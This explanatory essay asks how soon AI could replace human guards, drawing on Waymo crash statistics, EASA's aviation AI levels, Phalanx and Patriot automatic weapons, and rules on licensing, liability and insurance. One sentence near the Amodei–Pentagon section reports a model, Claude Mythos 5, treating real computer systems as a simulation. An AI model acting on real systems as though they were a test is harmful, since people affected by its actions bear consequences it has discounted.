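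Cars also have an easier way to fail safely than guards do. A car that can't make sense of a junction can usually stop, but a guard that stops when confused lets the intruder through. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in this way during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which blocked traffic but was far better than driving blindly.

### Does every nine take the same work?

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work. In their first 71.1 million driverless miles, up to about March 2025, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. By June 2026 the total was about 80, so the next 200.2 million miles brought about 46. The improvement between the two periods, in nines, is:

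log₁₀((34 ÷ 71.1) ÷ (46 ÷ 200.2)) ≈ log₁₀(2.1) ≈ 0.3

The crash rate roughly halved, which is about a third of a nine. Because mileage was growing quickly, the typical mile in the second period came perhaps 15 months after the typical mile in the first. At that pace a full nine would take about four years, compared with the 20 to 30 months that Karpathy's account of Tesla implies. But the numbers are small enough to be consistent with anything from two and a half to ten years.

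This measure may understate Waymo's progress. About 34 of the 80 crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo did only 41% better than human drivers, and better software can't stop every inattentive driver from hitting a car from behind. Waymo also added new cities between the two periods. Most importantly, the calculation measures time, while Karpathy's rule is about work. Waymo doesn't publish how much engineering went into each improvement, and if its effort grew over the period, the later progress required more work than the dates suggest.

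Older evidence suggests that Karpathy's rule is too optimistic. In the military command system that Littlewood and Strigini described, testing time grew almost twelvefold while the time between failures less than quadrupled. If that relationship had continued, each extra nine would have required about 60 times as much total testing as the one before. Testing had already removed the common faults, and the remaining ones occurred so rarely that they took far longer to find.

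The blind spots in Waymo's software fit this explanation. Floodwater, construction zones and school buses are separate problems, and solving one does little to solve the others. A new method could solve many at once, as better image recognition probably did earlier, so progress need not always slow down. But this record contains no evidence that later nines take less effort. A forecast that assumes equal effort for each nine of an AI guard's reliability is more likely to be too early than too late.

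### Would faster AI progress shorten the wait?

Patel put a good objection to Karpathy. Developers of self-driving cars spent much of their time teaching the software to see and to cope with unfamiliar situations. Current AI models can do much of this before anyone trains them for a particular job, so putting one in a new job might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced that the models generalise so well, but he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything that touches the physical world.

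On this argument, AI should advance faster in network defence and control rooms than in patrols, because the first two need little new hardware. A developer can copy software to 1,000 control rooms in a day, whereas Waymo has to buy and equip every car.

Faster AI shortens only some of the wait, however. Suppose that four of the six years between Karpathy's ride and the public launch went on engineering, and two on collecting evidence and winning approval. Engineering at ten times the speed would cut the total to:

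4 ÷ 10 + 2 = 2.4 years

Making the engineering a hundred times faster would save only about another four months. At a high-stakes post, gathering evidence is likely to take a larger share of the time than in this invented split, because Waymo's cars meet other road users every minute, while a nuclear store may go a century without an attack. AI can help here too, by using simulations to find weaknesses or by designing better trials, but it can't make staged intruders cross a muddy field faster or show how next winter's fog will affect the cameras.

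### What aviation asks for before the pilot can leave

A British Trident airliner made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in June 1965. Airliners now routinely land themselves in thick fog, but they still carry two pilots, partly because landing is one of the most predictable parts of a flight. Replacing what pilots do when something unexpected happens is harder, and the same may be true of guards.

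The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to allow AI in aviation at three levels, which differ in how much authority the human keeps. It published its roadmap in 2020 and revised it in 2023.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Expected timing in the 2020 roadmap | What approval demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides | First approvals around 2025 | A defined set of operating conditions, controlled training data, and tests on data kept separate from training |
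| 2 | Shares tasks with a person, who oversees it and can take over | After 2025 | All of the above, plus proof that the person can understand the AI and take over in time |
| 3 | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard at most | 2035 or later for airliners | No detailed requirements yet |

The requirements for the first two levels would suit a guard post well. A developer has to state the conditions the AI will work in, show that the training data cover them, and explain what happens outside them. EASA's guidance also assumes that the model doesn't keep learning in service, so the version in the aircraft is the one the developer tested. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first formal rules on AI, which cover only levels 1 and 2.

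Even removing one of two pilots from the controls is difficult. Manufacturers wanted to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. EASA studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and no colleague would be there to notice a mistake. EASA's standard was the safety of the present two-pilot crew, a much clearer benchmark than most guard posts have.

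China's regulator has moved faster with smaller aircraft. It certified the EH216-S, a pilotless two-seat electric aircraft, in October 2023, and in March 2025 allowed two companies to carry paying passengers in it. The wait was shorter than is usual in aviation because the job was made simpler. The aircraft flies short planned routes while staff watch from the ground. An owner could also simplify an AI guard's job by giving it one door, one list of authorised people and a rule for everyone else.

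### Automatic weapons already in service

Armed forces have let machines fire by themselves for more than 40 years, mostly at missiles. The Phalanx, a naval gun, finds incoming threats by radar, and in automatic mode it tracks and fires at them without waiting for an order. The crew decides when to turn this mode on and can stop the gun, but a missile may leave them only seconds to react, so in practice they have to trust it. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen when it was about a mile from the ship.

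Turning such a weapon off has risks too. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired.

The Patriot air defence system can also fire automatically or leave the decision to its operators. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The next day, an American F-16 pilot, believing a Patriot was about to attack, fired on its radar. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

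The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. It also pointed to poor identification of friendly aircraft and weak links between the batteries and the rest of the air defences. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The error rate depends on which of these numbers goes underneath:

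2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005% of friendly flights

2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18% of targets engaged

The system did not engage friendly aircraft on more than 99.99% of their flights, yet almost one in five of the targets it engaged was friendly. This is the same base-rate problem as in the gate example. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast-moving objects would be hostile, but it was used in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

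Sentry guns, which aim at people, have remained under closer control. South Korea unveiled the SGR-A1 in 2006 for its border with North Korea. It combines cameras, heat sensors and a machine gun, and can demand a password from anyone who approaches. Accounts differ on whether it could fire by itself, but its maker said a person had to give the order. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, designed the Super aEgis II to fire automatically. The BBC reported in 2015 that customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to shoot.

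Customers asked for less autonomy than the maker offered, which suggests that technology wasn't the main obstacle. A missile approaching a ship at hundreds of miles an hour is nearly always a threat, and shooting down a harmless object approaching that fast seldom kills anyone. But a person approaching a fence may be a defector, a farmer or a lost child, and there is usually time to ask.

### How reliable does the Pentagon think AI is?

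US policy doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. Besides the approvals described earlier, the Department of Defense's directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That may mean deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot. The weapon must pass realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt, and be tested again after any changes. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval when the military need is urgent. The update that the White House ordered in June could change all of this.

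Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known public argument that AI isn't ready. Amodei (2026) wrote on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and didn't oppose them in principle. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department hadn't accepted.

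In its public reply, the Pentagon said little about reliability. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the military (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It also said that it did not intend to remove humans from decisions about targets, which would leave the two sides fairly close in practice. Nolan suggests that the dispute may have depended on what each side meant by "autonomous". The dispute led to the supply-chain ruling described earlier.

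Neither side published a failure rate, so the exchange is weak evidence of how reliable AI is. Amodei was speaking against his company's immediate financial interest, which makes his judgement more credible, though a reputation for caution may also be worth money. His statement is more than nine months old, and AI has improved quickly since. But in a later incident, Claude Mythos 5 treated real computer systems as a simulation, and that kind of misjudgement would be disastrous in a weapon.

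His claim is consistent with the long service of Phalanx because he was talking about general-purpose models like Claude. Phalanx follows narrow rules about an object's speed and course. It can't decide whether someone at a checkpoint is surrendering, and nobody relies on it to do so. Similarly, in civilian guarding, a simple door controller may be ready for unsupervised work long before a general AI that can talk to visitors.

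### Licences, liability and insurance

Civilian guards usually need a licence. California requires them to be at least 18, pass a criminal record check and complete 40 hours of training, some of it after they start work. In Britain, people who watch public CCTV under a security contract need a separate licence. These requirements cover whether a person seems trustworthy and knows the law, but don't measure how many intruders the person misses.

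Applying such rules to an AI would make little sense, because it has no criminal record to check and "40 hours of training" has no clear meaning for software. If lawmakers treated the AI as equipment, like a burglar alarm, it might need no licence, even if it replaced every licensed guard at a site. It would be better to license a specific version for a specific kind of post, based on test results, and to require a new check after major updates. The company running the AI could hold the licence and name someone responsible, which would partly meet Matusek's demand for accountability.

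The EU's AI Act contains some of the pieces. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. The list includes remote facial recognition, much police and border work, and safety components in some critical infrastructure. The Act exempts military systems, and the list doesn't clearly cover a camera that detects an intruder without identifying anyone.

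Where the rules do apply, suppliers must manage risks, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Two qualified people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border agencies. So a camera system could not pick a banned visitor's face out of a crowd and lock the doors by itself. This rule does not cover a gate that only checks an employee's face against their own badge.

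Liability is easier to settle in advance than reliability. If a guard carelessly lets in an attacker, victims can often sue the guard's employer, but an AI's mistake might be the fault of the owner, the installer or the developer. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Injured people won't have to prove that the supplier was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Suppliers also can't escape liability just because a criminal exploited the defect. But a warehouse company can't use the law to claim for stolen stock, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used only for business.

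In the United States, the SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve security products and services, which limits what their sellers owe after a terrorist attack. Applicants have to carry insurance and show that the product works. The limit on liability encourages companies to develop protection against rare disasters, but it could also weaken a seller's incentive to find the last few blind spots.

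Insurers can help set standards by charging more for weak security, if they have enough claims to learn from. The warehouse in the earlier example lost an average of $10,000 a year to burglars who got past the guard. An insurer covering 1,000 such warehouses would soon notice if an AI did worse. The nuclear store's average loss was only ten times as large, but it would come as a single claim of $100 billion perhaps once in a million years. Insurers could not use past claims to check that estimate, and no ordinary insurer could pay such a claim.

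Some insurers are wary even of smaller risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An owner who replaces a human guard with an AI could find out only after a break-in that the policy no longer covers the loss.

### What could start before the AI is ready

While preparing to launch in London and Munich, Waymo announced that Allianz Partners would help it build systems for insurance, claims and safety research there. Much of the other work on AI guards could likewise proceed alongside the engineering.

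| Work | Can start now | Has to wait for the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Decide who issues licences, for which posts, and on what evidence | License a particular version |
| Liability | Decide who pays after a miss or a wrongful shooting | Apply the rules to a real case |
| Insurance | Write policies and collect claims from human guards as a baseline | Set prices from the AI's own claims |
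| Testing | Build test sites, record staged intrusions and measure how often human guards fail | Test the exact version, including with outside attackers |
| Staffing | Train people to supervise AI and take over from it | Remove those people |

Measuring how well human guards perform is probably the most urgent of these jobs, because owners can start tonight and the results will be useful even if AI falls short. It would also prevent suppliers from promising to match a standard that nobody has measured, a problem EASA avoided by using two pilots as its benchmark.

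The times in the last column are harder to shorten, because testers can't start on the final version until developers stop changing it. If owners remove guards too early, they also lose the people who know how to run the site when the AI fails. Owners could reduce this risk by withdrawing supervision in stages, starting with quiet hours and with doors where a mistake can be undone. Armed posts may not allow such a gradual start, because even the first wrongful shot can't be undone.
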